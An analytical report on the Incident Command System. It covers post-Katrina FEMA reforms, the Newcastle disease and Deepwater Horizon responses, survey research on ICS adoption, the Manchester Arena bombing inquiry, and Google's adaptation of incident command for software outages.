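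The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a stronger FEMA in *Actions Taken to Implement the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006* (2008). FEMA stayed inside DHS, but its head now reported directly to the secretary, who could no longer make large cuts to FEMA's powers or functions without a new law. FEMA took over most of the department's preparedness work, including maintaining NIMS and the national plan. The act also called for a reserve of staff for large disasters and a plan to rebuild FEMA's workforce.

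The law addressed the conflict between Allen and Lokey. A Principal Federal Official could no longer direct or replace the incident command structure, or give orders to the Federal Coordinating Officer. In January 2008 DHS replaced the National Response Plan with the National Response Framework, which repeated these limits and made the Federal Coordinating Officer the main federal official for coordinating the response in the field. In an appropriations act for 2008, Congress also barred DHS from spending money on a Principal Federal Official in disasters declared under the Stafford Act. DHS officials told GAO that they had not deployed one in such a disaster since Katrina.

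The post of Principal Federal Official survived for other emergencies. DHS gave GAO the example of a cyberattack that disables a hydroelectric dam's software and causes a flood. A Principal Federal Official could manage the federal response to the attack, while a Federal Coordinating Officer coordinated the response to the flood. This would again divide one event between two federal officials, though more clearly than in 2005. They would still have to agree on what to do if, for example, investigators wanted to preserve the dam's computers and engineers wanted to restart them.

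These changes did much less to address problems with military command. Limits on the Principal Federal Official could prevent another dispute like the one between Allen and Lokey, but they did not address Honoré's separate chain of command or a governor's refusal to give up control of the National Guard.

State and local officials also had little influence on the new framework, although they would have to work with it. The law had created a National Advisory Council so that they could advise on such plans. The council first met on October 22, 2007, the last day for public comments on the draft. FEMA sent it a copy in December, and council members returned individual comments about a month before publication.

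GAO counted about 300 requirements in the law and found that FEMA and DHS had at least begun work on most of them. It did not judge whether any of that work would improve a response. FEMA cited its performance in Hurricanes Gustav and Ike in 2008 as a sign of progress, but GAO had not assessed those responses. As of August 2008, three years after DHS failed to use its annex for catastrophes, FEMA had not revised the annex to fit the new framework.

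## Two long emergencies with unfamiliar tasks: a poultry disease outbreak and the Deepwater Horizon spill

Katrina did most of its harm within days, which left Louisiana's officials no time to learn a command system they hardly knew. Moynihan notes that an ICS organization takes time to set up, so it works poorly when an event's main effects come very quickly. Responders had much longer in two other emergencies. Agencies in California and other western states spent almost a year, from the autumn of 2002, responding to an outbreak of exotic Newcastle disease, a virus that kills poultry. In 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico leaked for nearly three months after an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon.

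Both jobs were largely new to the people doing them. The United States had not had a similar outbreak since the early 1970s, and the leaking well was about a mile under the sea. The government also depended on BP, the company responsible for the accident, for much of the equipment and knowledge it needed at the well.

### The outbreak of 2002–03

Newcastle disease is harmless to people but kills almost every bird in an unvaccinated flock, and it can kill vaccinated birds too. A farm worker can carry it to the next farm in droppings on a boot. In *Leveraging Collaborative Networks in Infrequent Emergency Situations*, Moynihan (2005) traces the discovery of the outbreak to an owner of backyard game fowl in Compton, Los Angeles County, who asked a local vet why some birds had died. The vet sent the birds to a California animal health laboratory on September 25, 2002, and the laboratory made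 a first diagnosis the next day.

A federal laboratory in Iowa had to confirm the diagnosis, which it did on October 1. By then officials had quarantined the Compton property and killed its birds. Richard Breitmeyer, the state veterinarian, and Paul Ugstad, his counterpart in California for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), made the first decisions together. They used the people and money California already had, without waiting for a promise of federal funds.

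They were still too late to stop the disease at its source. Annette Whiteford, a state official who became joint area commander of the response, said it had spread fairly widely before anyone discovered it. Nobody established how it reached California.

The task force that grew out of these first decisions included ten major state and federal agencies, among them the California Highway Patrol and the US Forest Service. It had about 2,500 people at its largest, and more than 7,000 served in it at some point. The task force found the disease on 932 properties and destroyed 4.5 million birds. The outbreak affected 19 counties in five states. Forty-two countries and the European Union, which then had 15 members, restricted trade, at an estimated cost of $167 million. Officials lifted the last quarantine restrictions on September 16, 2003, 350 days after the federal laboratory's confirmation.

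Temporary workers provided 45 percent of the estimated 256,182 workdays, USDA agencies 36 percent and California state employees 15 percent. On average, about 730 people worked each day over the 350 days.

### Backyard birds and three-week rotations

California's planners had prepared for foreign animal diseases, but they expected an outbreak mainly on large commercial farms, as in the past. This one was often in backyards, many in Hispanic neighborhoods of cities. A commercial farm has a known address and an owner who can say how many birds there are, but to find backyard birds the task force had to go through neighborhoods and ask. Veterinarians believed that the early cases were birds bred for cockfighting, which is illegal in California even though owning game fowl is legal, so some owners probably did not want to talk to officials. Cockfights also bring together unvaccinated birds from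 different parts of the state, so they spread the disease easily.

Members of the task force argued at first about whether ICS suited the job. The question was reasonable, because crews can usually see where a wildfire is burning, but many birds with Newcastle disease die without showing signs of it. NIMS, which the federal government published in 2004, the year after the outbreak, warned that events that have no single site or that develop over a long time would be hard to manage with the usual ICS structure.

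Much of the work was also unlike anything in a fire department's procedures. Teams had to kill birds humanely, disinfect yards, enforce quarantines and trace how the disease had spread between properties. They put healthy "sentinel" birds on cleaned properties to see whether the birds fell ill. Appraisers had to put a fair price on fighting cocks, pets and exotic birds so that the government could compensate the owners. The ICS chart showed team leaders whom to report to, but not how to value these birds.

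Staff turnover made all of this harder. Apart from a few senior managers and the temporary workers, most people were on loan from their agencies for three weeks at a time, and the outbreak lasted for almost 17 of these rotations. If a new arrival needed three days to learn the job, that took up a seventh of the rotation, and someone experienced had to spend those days teaching. Moynihan describes major problems with consistency as a result, along with the constant work of training and supervising new people.

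### How the task force learned

The task force dealt with turnover partly by turning the better methods people found in the field into written standard procedures for every team. A veterinarian who found a good way to search a block of houses would be back at her own agency within the month, but her replacement could read how she had done it. Moynihan credits this gradual work with making the teams more consistent and effective.

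A faster laboratory test probably helped most. At the beginning, results took more than a week, so a team that suspected an infection had to either leave the birds where they were while it waited or kill birds that might be healthy. During the outbreak, the task force developed a test that gave results within hours, so teams could confirm or rule out an infection the same day and send disinfection crews where they were needed.

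The task force also had software for assigning work and passing reports from field teams to the incident commanders. It later became essential, but it was still in development when the outbreak began, so its users were learning it while others were presumably still fixing it.

The arguments about ICS faded too, as people worked out how to apply it to a disease. Agencies normally build trust over years of dealing with one another. The task force had less time, but its members worked long days together on an urgent problem and saw the leaders of the two main agencies cooperate well. According to research that Moynihan cites, repeated contact makes promises more believable because anyone who breaks one has to face the same people again. Three-week rotations weakened this effect for most staff, which made the few managers who stayed more important.

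### Why a year was long enough

The task force could recover from a bad start because it did the same jobs repeatedly. If a team disinfected a yard badly in November, managers could correct the method before the next yard. At one action plan a day, they would have had 350 rounds of planning over the outbreak. People at the Superdome had no second evacuation in which to use what they had learned from the first.

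Over 11 months, the task force also had time to build things it lacked at the start. It was worth developing a laboratory test and finishing a piece of software, because most of the work that would benefit from them was still to come. Few agencies would try to finish software during a hurricane, and a 12-hour fire is too short for anyone to develop a laboratory test.

But time to learn helps only if the damage done in the meantime is bearable. Newcastle disease kept spreading while the teams learned, and better preparation would surely have saved some of the 4.5 million birds. A long outbreak can also be ruinous. Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 led to the slaughter of between 6 and 10 million animals, at a direct cost of more than $10.6 billion. The Newcastle task force contained the disease before it seriously damaged the national poultry industry.

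It is harder to say how much of this was due to ICS. The people Moynihan interviewed agreed that the task force became much more effective, but they were judging their own work. The faster test is firmer evidence of progress, although scientists could have developed it under another command structure. ICS deserves more credit for giving thousands of people on short rotations a position and a supervisor when they arrived.

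### The responsible party in the command post

In the Newcastle outbreak, government agencies ran the response and private workers supplied much of the labor. US oil-spill law gives a private company a much larger role. The federal government wrote its rules for spills, called the National Contingency Plan, in 1968, after the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled 37 million gallons of oil off England. Congress had the plan expanded after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska, where responders had trouble communicating and getting equipment into place. New rules in 1994 gave federal officials more power over the response and required planners to consider the worst possible spill.

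*Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, explains how the plan works. The Coast Guard chooses an officer in advance as Federal On-Scene Coordinator for each stretch of coast. After a spill, this officer forms a unified command with a state official and the responsible party, which is the company that is legally liable for the accident and must take part in the response. If the three cannot agree, the federal coordinator decides.

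Including the company is practical because it usually knows the ship or well better than anyone else, and it can hire contractors immediately. It also has to pay, so a company representative at the command post can commit money on the spot. A government that shut the company out would still have to ask it for drawings, equipment and engineers.

The risk is that the company helps make decisions in which it has a large financial interest. The federal coordinator's final say is meant to guard against this, but a coordinator who relies on the company's engineers may not know enough to see when the company is wrong.

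### BP's estimates and the government's scientists

The Deepwater Horizon exploded on April 20, 2010, while its crew was finishing BP's exploratory Macondo well. Eleven crew members died, as Graham and Reilly, who had led the commission on the spill, told a House committee in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011). The oil stopped flowing on July 15, 86 days after the explosion, but sealing the well permanently took longer.

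On the day the oil stopped flowing, about 44,000 responders and more than 6,870 vessels were at work. Crews had about 780 miles (4.12 million feet) of floating barrier, called boom. The response also included 17,500 National Guard troops from the Gulf states.

BP was central to the response from the start. It immediately opened a command post in Houston, and Coast Guard officers went there to turn it into a full incident command post. On April 23, the Coast Guard set up its regional headquarters in a BP training facility in Robert, Louisiana, according to *Unified Command*, a page on the response from IADC, the drilling contractors' trade association.

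BP first estimated that the well was leaking 1,000 barrels a day. That figure stood until April 28, when government scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) estimated 5,000. The next day, the Coast Guard declared a "spill of national significance" for the first time, and the government added a national level of command. Even NOAA's figure was far too low, and later government estimates were above 50,000 barrels a day. BP had an interest in a low figure because its penalties would depend partly on how much oil had escaped. Whether or not that affected its estimate, the government needed its own figures.

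Responders insisted to the National Commission's staff that the low estimates had not slowed the cleanup. They said they had disbelieved the estimates and assumed the worst, as long-standing Coast Guard policy required. The staff thought better information might still have brought people, equipment and a national commander sooner. Other interviews support the staff's view. Nearly all the responders had expected BP to get the well under control, and one senior Coast Guard official thought the oil would not come ashore and hesitated to open more command posts.

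The size of a spill depends on how long the leak lasts as well as its rate, so someone can assume the worst about the rate and still badly underestimate the total. At 5,000 barrels a day, a leak would release 50,000 barrels in ten days and 430,000 in 86 days. Responders who expected a quick fix were therefore preparing for a much smaller spill than they got. The staff described this as treating a "campaign" as an "incident".

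Stopping the leak was a separate job from cleaning up, and the government was even less prepared for it at the start. *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet about two other commission papers, concludes that industry and government were "completely unprepared for a major catastrophe" before the blowout. One of those papers surveyed major oil companies and found it hard to identify what, if anything, they had spent on better cleanup technology.

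Yet the blog considers the later work on the well impressive. Government scientists with little background in deep-sea petroleum engineering quickly established meaningful oversight of BP. This was the spill's closest parallel to the faster poultry test, because in both cases the government became able to check something for itself during the emergency. But the scientists had to learn from BP's own operation while oil was flowing into the Gulf, because the government had not built up this expertise beforehand.

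### The public's doubts and the order to triple

The law made a Coast Guard officer the final authority, but many people thought BP was running the response. The National Commission's staff did not decide whether BP had too much control or only appeared to. The impression is understandable because the regional headquarters was in a BP building, one of the main command posts had begun as BP's own, and everyone was waiting for BP to stop the leak.

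Admiral Thad Allen became National Incident Commander at the end of April. The plan required him to take over public communication from the Federal On-Scene Coordinator and coordinate resources nationally, but gave little other guidance. Allen sensibly decided that he and his staff would handle politicians, reporters and high-level strategy, and leave operations to the command posts. His role had been quite different in 2005, when he ran operations in New Orleans after Katrina.

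It did not keep politics away from the responders. In a Pew poll in early May, 38 percent approved of President Obama's handling of the spill and 36 percent disapproved. By May 27, polls showed that 60 percent of adults thought the government was doing a poor job. The questions differed, so the figures do not measure how far opinion moved, but the later one was clearly bad for the White House. At the end of May, Obama announced that he would triple the federal people and resources on the spill.

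Coast Guard responders thought they were already using everything they had. They tripled their numbers anyway and, for Louisiana at least, recorded their progress in a regular report called "Status on Tripling". Allen's staff felt obliged to buy every oil-collecting vessel, or skimmer, they could find, even though responders on the water said they had enough. Crews also began laying boom wherever they could.

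Responders said the order strained the Coast Guard's other work and may have been a poor use of a stretched force in a long campaign. They had an interest in defending their earlier effort, but their complaint about the skimmers is specific and plausible. The Newcastle task force had time to improve its methods. In the Gulf, the public also had weeks to watch oil spread, and elected officials had to show that they were doing something about it.

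The Coast Guard also had staffing problems. The spill came as its members were moving to new posts, and officials worried about running out of reservists if the work lasted into the fall. Four officers served in turn as Federal On-Scene Coordinator, including Admiral Mary Landry, who handed over the role on June 1 to prepare her district for hurricane season.

### Officials who expected hurricane rules

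State and local officials on the Gulf Coast were used to the Stafford Act, under which states normally lead and ask for federal help. They treated the spill as a disaster, declared states of emergency and activated their own emergency agencies. Under the oil-spill plan, however, a federal officer leads from the start and the company pays.

Suppose a Louisiana parish president wants boom along a marsh. After a hurricane, he would ask the state for what the parish lacked, and the state could pass the request to FEMA. After the spill, a command made up of the Coast Guard, the states and BP made the decision, and his parish had no seat of its own. If the command refused, he would have good reason to send out his own boats, because he might know the marsh better than anyone at the command post and his voters would still expect him to protect it.

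The plan did give local governments a part in preparing for spills, through committees of federal, state and local staff that wrote a plan for each area. But a parish employee who attended committee meetings could not bind a parish president who had never heard of the meetings. By early May, the president of St. Bernard Parish was suggesting that the federal government was too slow.

Separate state and local efforts added people and boats, but they also led to freelancing again. A commander cannot easily decide where to put the remaining boom without knowing where a parish has put its own. The agencies knew ICS far better than Louisiana's agencies had in 2005, but they could not use it to settle a disagreement about which law should determine who had authority over what.

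### What each response could learn, and from whom

| | Newcastle disease | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 350 days from confirmation to the end of the last quarantine | 86 days from the explosion until the oil stopped |
| People at work | About 2,500 at the peak | About 44,000 on July 15 |
| Main surprise | Infected birds in backyards | A leak in very deep water that went on for months |
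| Technical knowledge | Mostly government and university laboratories and veterinarians | Mostly BP and its contractors |
| Money | The government compensated bird owners | BP was liable for the response |

Both responses improved with time, but the Newcastle task force had many more chances to use what it learned than BP's engineers did. It dealt with 932 infected properties and could improve its methods from one to the next. Crews who cleaned beaches could also improve as they went, but the engineers worked for three months on a single well, and oil kept flowing whenever an attempt to stop it failed.

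The Newcastle task force already had established methods in quarantine, slaughter and disinfection, but had to adapt them to backyards and cities. Nobody had a comparable set of proven methods ready for closing the Macondo well, a mile underwater. More ICS training would have helped the Newcastle teams start faster, but it could not have given the Coast Guard a way to close the well.

The biggest difference was that the oil spill response depended on a private company. The Newcastle task force hired private workers for nearly half its workdays and even employed a public relations firm, but it could replace any of them. It did need the bird owners, who knew where the birds were, so it met with them and their clubs, and the promise of compensation gave them some reason to cooperate. BP had the opposite incentive, since more oil meant a larger bill. The Coast Guard could overrule BP but still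 needed its help, and governments could be in the same position with an AI developer whose own model had caused an emergency. Putting BP in the unified command gave the government access to the company's people and equipment, and independent scientists gave it a way to question what BP told it. The oil-spill plan had provided for BP's role in advance, but the government had to arrange much of the independent scientific help after the explosion.

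## What research says about where the system works

Case studies of famous disasters cannot show how often ICS works, because disasters often become famous for unusually good or bad responses. Researchers have looked for more general patterns by comparing disasters, surveying commanders and asking local governments how they use the system. There is less of this research than one would expect for a national requirement. In *Just How Standard is the NIMS Standard*, a talk to emergency managers, Jensen (2011) could point to only a handful of earlier studies on NIMS. In a 2016 review, Jensen and Thompson still called the research on ICS "scant, but widening".

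### Nine disasters and three favorable conditions

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined nine disasters that FEMA's urban search and rescue teams responded to. They found ICS useful for a range of response work, but its usefulness depended on the incident and the organizations involved. ICS worked best when its users were part of a community, when the job was routine for them, and when there was little "emergence". Disaster sociologists use this word for the new groups and new ways of doing things that appear after a disaster, such as neighbors who start digging through rubble or a church that becomes a supply depot.

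These conditions matter because a crew is more likely to follow the reporting lines on an organization chart if they know the people on it. The title does little to help an operations chief who has never dealt with a poultry disease. A newly formed group has no place on the chart and hasn't been trained to read it.

A catastrophe tends to remove all three conditions at once, because it brings in strangers, creates unfamiliar tasks and attracts volunteers. It is also when a country most wants a common system. Buck and colleagues therefore called ICS a "partial solution". They predicted that NIMS, which tries to make ICS a comprehensive principle of disaster management, probably would not succeed as intended. They extended their argument to recovery, reconstruction and the prevention of future damage, but their evidence is weaker for those stages because it comes from nine search and rescue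 operations.

### What veteran commanders valued

For *The Incident Command System* (2000), Cole emailed a questionnaire to 206 current and former senior members of California's 17 major incident teams, and 122 replied. On average, respondents had spent 26.6 years in the fire service and had used ICS for 17.7 years. They rated 16 features of the system on a scale from 1 (a great weakness) to 10 (a great strength).

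The predefined hierarchy scored highest (8.80), followed by uniform terms (8.73), a structure that grows and shrinks (8.70), incident action plans (8.68) and span of control (8.42). The lowest scores were for agreement on changes to the system (6.23), work with nongovernment organizations (6.27), consistent use across agencies (6.61) and work with non-fire agencies (6.84).

Every feature scored above 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, so Cole concluded that these commanders saw no real weaknesses in ICS, only some strengths that were weaker than others. That conclusion is too generous, because the commanders had risen to the top of their profession by using ICS, and someone who found it unworkable would probably not have been surveyed. Cole had also served on one of the teams himself. The ranking is more informative than the scores, because a general fondness for the system should raise all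 16 scores by about the same amount. The commanders rated ICS highest for organizing people who already knew it and lowest for including anyone else.

Critics of ICS had said much the same ten years earlier. Cole quotes a 1990 article in which the sociologists Wenger, Quarantelli and Dynes called ICS particularly weak at including relief and welfare agencies and unreceptive to volunteers. They also complained that for some departments, having ICS meant only that someone was "in charge" of the site. Since the system's critics and its most experienced users named the same weakness, it is probably real. The two groups disagreed more about the transfer of command, which the critics thought was likely to lose information. The commanders gave it 7.50, but they were used to formal briefings, and a department that rarely hands over command might do much worse.

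### Counties that adopted the standard and changed it

Jensen's *The Current NIMS Implementation Behavior of United States Counties* surveyed a national random sample of county emergency managers in 2010, and 355 took part. She asked how far their counties used NIMS, on a scale from "not at all" to "as designed". The answers formed a rough bell curve, with most counties in the middle, using a modified version of the system. By then, federal preparedness money had depended on adoption for at least four years.

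Modifying a standard is not necessarily harmful. After Jensen's talk, a listener from New York said his region had made minor changes to ICS, but its responders had still worked without trouble six hours' drive from home. The survey did not cover what the counties had changed, so it can't show how many of the changes were that harmless. If one county renames its sections and the next merges two of them, a crew that crosses the county line has to ask who does what, which ICS was supposed to make unnecessary.

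The emergency managers may also have overestimated how much of NIMS their counties used. In a small follow-up, Jensen sent the same questions to fire chiefs, police, public health officials and others in some of the counties, and found that the managers' estimates were consistently too high. Fire and public health departments reported using NIMS most, and law enforcement and public works least. Jensen warned against generalizing from so few replies.

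Official measures show much higher adoption. *Emergency Management in County Government* (2019), a survey by the National Association of Counties, found that 95 percent of counties formally endorsed NIMS and over 90 percent of their emergency management staff had completed the training. Only 245 of 2,117 small counties replied, and counties with active programs were probably more likely to answer. But even if the figures are right, they don't contradict Jensen's, because a county can pass a resolution endorsing NIMS, train its staff and still run its emergencies much as it did before.

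Jensen also found that counties followed NIMS more closely if they thought the policy had clear goals, realistic deadlines, adequate technical and financial support, and real incentives and penalties. Believing in the system and having enough staff also helped. It made no difference whether a county was rural, how much federal preparedness money it had received or how experienced its emergency manager was.

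Good relationships and shared goals and resources among local organizations also predicted what counties did, but not what they intended to do. This makes ICS harder to evaluate. Counties with good relationships would probably respond better under any system, so if they also use more of ICS, a simple comparison of counties will overstate how much ICS helps.

Limited research suggests that hospitals comply with ICS at a much higher rate than Jensen found among counties. According to Jensen, hospitals must comply to keep their accreditation, and inspectors check in person. Enforcement can apparently produce adoption, at least of the parts an inspector can see on a visit.

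### A good response that used little of the system

*NIMS in Action* (Jensen 2008) describes the response to a tornado that hit an unnamed city in the spring of 2008. The tornado destroyed nearly 60 homes and businesses and sent more than 170 people for medical treatment, but killed nobody. Jensen and another researcher arrived the next day and interviewed 37 people at the state and city emergency operations centers. The city had money, experience with hurricanes, regular exercises and long-standing agreements with its neighbors. Jensen expected that if any place would use NIMS in full, this one would.

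The response used only parts of the Incident Command System. Responders set up a command post with a commander, a staging area and common terms, but nobody interviewed at the state level had noticed a unified command or the usual division into sections. The command post ordered its own equipment, although the plan gave that job to the operations center. At the center, binders explaining each person's duties stayed on the shelf. Most of the first shift had NIMS training, but most of the people who relieved them did not. Some of those with training had taken it six months earlier and could not remember enough to use it. One city employee said they needed more training, but not "check-the-box training."

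By all accounts the response was still a success. Search teams finished in less than 24 hours. Most of the state officials credited working relationships and the region's joint planning and exercises rather than ICS. Two five-person incident management teams then introduced daily action plans and standard forms, which the city's staff found useful for organizing the early recovery. This is weak evidence against Buck and colleagues' doubts about ICS in recovery, because it comes from only a few days in one city.

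The tornado was also fairly easy to manage because the damage was concentrated in four neighborhoods and the helpers came from nearby departments that already knew each other. Several people told Jensen that informal arrangements like theirs would be hard to manage in a national emergency. She later said of her county survey that only another disaster on the scale of Katrina would show whether uneven adoption matters.

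### Command or network

Many disaster sociologists think command is the wrong model. Most of the people who act after a disaster are not under anyone's command, and in the United States nobody has the legal power to command them. They coordinate with one another directly, often through people they already know. On this view, a central commander is a bottleneck who knows too little and decides too late. A commentary on FireRescue1, a news site for firefighters, cites the verdict that command and control of disaster has never worked, and traces NIMS to the belief that people can predict and control events if they find the right system.

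Some practitioners have narrower complaints. *Examining the utility of ICS*, a research paper on the experience of California's state fire agency, describes ICS as a system that wildland firefighters developed and others then imposed on organizations with very different missions. The agency often shares command with partners who don't know ICS and seem uncomfortable using it. Domestic Preparedness, a trade journal, argues that federal rules on adopting NIMS get more attention than whether people can do their jobs under it. It cites a Johns Hopkins University review of the unrest in Baltimore in April 2015, 11 years after NIMS came out. The review recommended that the city's police apply basic principles such as span of control and unity of command.

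Defenders reply that most of these failures come from poor training and partial use. They can cite San Diego in 2003 and Louisiana in 2005, where too few people knew how to run a command post. They also consider ICS more flexible than its critics allow, as it was in the fire department that Bigley and Roberts studied. Chang's *An Analysis of the Incident Command System* (2015) supports this view, drawing on two official documents, three online courses, and interviews with people who had used the system. Chang found that ICS has both rigid and flexible elements. He also identified nine decisions, including how responders set the span of control, that determine which elements dominate, so two commanders could follow the same doctrine and run very different organizations.

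The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In *The Structure of Effective Governance of Disaster Response Networks*, Nowell and colleagues (2017) asked 25 of the country's most senior wildfire commanders and deputies to mark on a grid which of the people and agencies involved in a large fire should be in active communication with each other. They kept only the links that at least 75 percent of respondents had marked.

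Only 14 percent of the possible links remained, and they formed a fairly dense core with sparser connections toward the edge. If the commanders had thought purely in terms of command, the network should have looked like a star, with everyone connected through the incident commander. The incident commander did have the most links, 22 against an average of 5.5, but the core also included the supervisor of the local national forest, who was not on the command team. The county sheriff connected people who otherwise had no link. A few responders had no links at all because the commanders could not agree on who should talk to them.

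The law explains much of this, because a management team has only the authority that someone delegates to it. If a national forest hires a team and the fire crosses onto county land, the team can do little there until the county delegates authority too. Other agencies may be responsible for evacuation, road closures and shelters. The commander gives orders to the crews assigned to the team but has to negotiate with everyone else, so a good commander needs both models. The study describes how 25 people think a wildfire response should look, but does not measure whether such responses go better.

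*A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (Jensen and Thompson, 2016) gives three reasons evaluations of ICS disagree: writers have different ideas of what it is, they study disasters of different sizes, and the places they study implement it differently. Observers of a practiced fire department and of the Superdome could therefore disagree about the system and both be right about what they saw. On balance, the review leans toward the critics and suggests that the system may be of limited use.

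### A joint doctrine that nobody followed: Manchester, 2017

Britain does not use ICS, but its emergency services had a common doctrine, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP), when a bomb killed 22 people at a Manchester Arena concert on May 22, 2017. JESIP was a response to the inquest into the London bombings of July 7, 2005, and is much simpler than ICS. Under JESIP, police, fire and ambulance commanders should meet at the scene or at least be in good contact, share what they know, and assess the risks together.

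The public inquiry into the attack, chaired by Sir John Saunders, published its findings on the emergency response in Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022). Garden Court North Chambers' *Second Manchester Arena Inquiry report heavily criticises emergency services’ response* (2022) summarizes the main conclusion as a complete failure of joint working. Saunders thought that inadequacies in the response had probably cost one victim's life, and that the youngest victim might have survived if the response had been better.

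After the Manchester Arena bombing, the commanders did not meet, and the emergency services had no effective communication. In Security Middle East's *Manchester Bombing Inquiry*, an expert calls the failure to agree quickly on a meeting point one of the major failings. The fire service sent engines to a station three miles away to wait for more information. According to IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*, firefighters reached the arena two hours after the explosion, and only one paramedic went in during the first 40 minutes. IFSEC Global reports that this paramedic thought the scene was relatively safe. If a fire commander had been standing beside an ambulance commander, the engines might have left much sooner.

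ASIS International reports that many of the failures in the response to the Manchester Arena bombing had already occurred in exercises or real emergencies. Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing* reports the inquiry's finding that Greater Manchester Police knew its duty officer, who had a central part in the first response, could become overloaded in such an attack. The inquiry also found that the force had failed to make JESIP part of how its officers and staff worked.

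Saunders said that if JESIP had worked, "things could and should have been very different". The inquiry called for more training and more practice of the right kind. Supporters of ICS make the same defense, and here it is fairly convincing, because we can see what a meeting of commanders would have changed. But the services had practiced a simple doctrine, and it still failed. Better exercises might fix that, but people under great stress may also go back to their own service's habits, whatever the doctrine says.

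*Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*, a 2025 qualitative study, found that treating an exercise as a performance weakened cooperation and kept organizations from discovering what their partners could do. One manager described exercises in which agencies were supposed to bring equipment and didn't. *Collaboration among emergency first responders at major incidents* draws on four focus groups with ambulance nurses, firefighters and police officers, who stressed communication, structured leadership and understanding one another's roles. Both studies record what practitioners think, and neither compares the results of different command systems.

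### What would count against ICS

The claim that ICS fails only when people use it badly can easily become impossible to refute. Every large response has some untrained officers and late plans, so people can always blame those when a response goes badly and still credit the system when one goes well.

*The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that the original California design was stronger on sharing information and on planning well beyond the next shift, including for contingencies. It says firefighters then adapted the system to increasingly routine fires, and later versions merged positions without keeping all of their tasks. The argument is plausible, and it fits the Deepwater Horizon spill, where responders prepared for a short incident but the response lasted several months. But it also gives defenders of ICS another way to explain away failures, because they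 can blame the current version even when people used it correctly.

A fair test would define good use of the system in advance. Observers could score agencies on whether each crew has one supervisor, whether plans reach supervisors before the shift starts, and whether the people in the main positions have practiced together in the past year. Researchers would then compare responses to disasters with similar damage. If the defenders are right, agencies with high scores should do better at tasks such as searching every street once, and their advantage should grow with the number of agencies involved. If high scorers did no better in large disasters, or did worse when many volunteers turned up, the defenders would be wrong. Researchers would also have to measure how well the agencies got along beforehand, for the reason Jensen's survey suggests.

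Large disasters are rare, so much of the data would have to come from exercises. Researchers could randomly assign teams with equal practice to ICS or a looser arrangement, give them the same simulated disaster, and time how long a warning takes to reach the people who need it. This would separate the effect of the structure from that of the people, though an exercise cannot reproduce real fear or pressure from elected officials.

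In *The Efficacy of Incident Management Teams and Emergent Multi-Organizational Networks*, Bailey (2016) surveyed responders in four Midwestern states and usefully compared members of standing incident management teams with non-members. But he asked them to judge their own biggest recent response, so the ratings cannot show whether the teams performed better or just thought more highly of their work.

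Trained people who use ICS probably coordinate better when many agencies are involved and events leave them time to plan, but nobody has tested this properly in a large disaster. The existing evidence already rules out the strongest defense of ICS, because the responders at Laguna Beach in 1993 were well trained in it and still could not keep up with the fire. The tornado response also shows that full use of ICS is not always necessary.

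According to Jensen's summary, Buck and colleagues agreed that the problems came from how people implemented ICS rather than from the system itself, but they thought it unlikely that everyone involved in disasters would ever implement it fully. Defending ICS by blaming implementation may therefore be of little practical use, even if the defense is correct, because a government deciding what to require has to judge the system as agencies will actually use it.

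The critics' theory also becomes impossible to refute if they count every successful improvisation as evidence for networks and blame every failed one on interference from above. Rescuers in New Orleans improvised a great deal, and they searched some neighborhoods twice and neglected others.

In the table below, "fairly strong" means several independent studies or cases agree, and "weak" means the condition is plausible but nobody has shown that it affects results. All the evidence comes from observation, surveys and interviews rather than controlled experiments.

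| Condition for success | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Responders already know and trust one another | The nine disasters of Buck and colleagues, the tornado study by Jensen, and the Virginia fire departments at the Pentagon | Fairly strong, though good relationships also help without ICS |
| The work is familiar | Buck and colleagues, and the slow start of the Newcastle disease task force | Moderate |
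| Few volunteers and improvised groups | Buck and colleagues, the low scores in the survey by Cole, and the volunteers in Oklahoma City | Moderate |
| People practice their roles often, together with other agencies | San Diego in 2003, Louisiana in 2005 and Manchester in 2017 | Fairly strong that too little practice does harm, weak on how much is enough |
| Enough trained people for every shift | The county survey and tornado study by Jensen, and the shortages in San Diego and Louisiana | Moderate |
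| Agencies agree on who is in charge or whose work comes first | Oklahoma City and the Pentagon, compared with the Superdome | Moderate, because the disasters were so different |
| Events move slowly enough for commanders to plan | Laguna Beach in 1993 and the Cedar fire in 2003 | Fairly strong |
| All agencies use the same version of ICS | Surveys by Cole and Jensen, which found that use varies widely | Weak |

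## Incident command in software companies and national cyber response

Engineers at a large software company belong to one organization and routinely handle outages, two advantages that Buck and colleagues linked to success with ICS. People who respond to a cyberattack on dozens of companies and government agencies often have neither advantage. Software companies have kept a recognizable form of incident command, while the US government coordinates its response to major cyberattacks without a commander.

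### Incident command at Google

Google bases its response to outages on ICS, according to *Incident Response*, a chapter of its handbook for the engineers who keep its services running. Whoever declares an incident normally becomes the incident commander and holds every role that nobody else has taken, as the first officer at a grass fire does. An operations lead works on the fault. A communications lead sends updates to the responders and everyone waiting for news.

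According to Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter from an earlier book, only the operations team should change the system during an incident. In its invented example, an engineer installs a fix during an outage without telling the colleague in charge, and the remaining servers restart and then crash. The chapter calls this freelancing, as firefighters do. It can be even more dangerous in software because one person's change can reach every server within seconds.

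| Part of ICS | Google's version |
|---|---|
| Incident commander | Kept, with the same power to delegate |
| Operations section | An operations lead and team |
| Information officer | A communications lead |
| Planning section | A planning lead in the earlier book, who arranges handovers and tracks changes to the system, but not one of the main roles in the later book |
| Logistics section | No separate role, though the planning lead orders dinner |
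| Safety officer, finance section | No equivalent |
| Written plan for each operational period | A shared document that responders edit throughout the incident |
| Unified command | No equivalent |

Most of the parts of ICS that Google doesn't use deal with problems its engineers seldom have, such as risking their lives, living in a camp for weeks or splitting costs among several governments. The slide deck *Incident Management At Google* accurately describes the company's system as "loosely modeled" on ICS.

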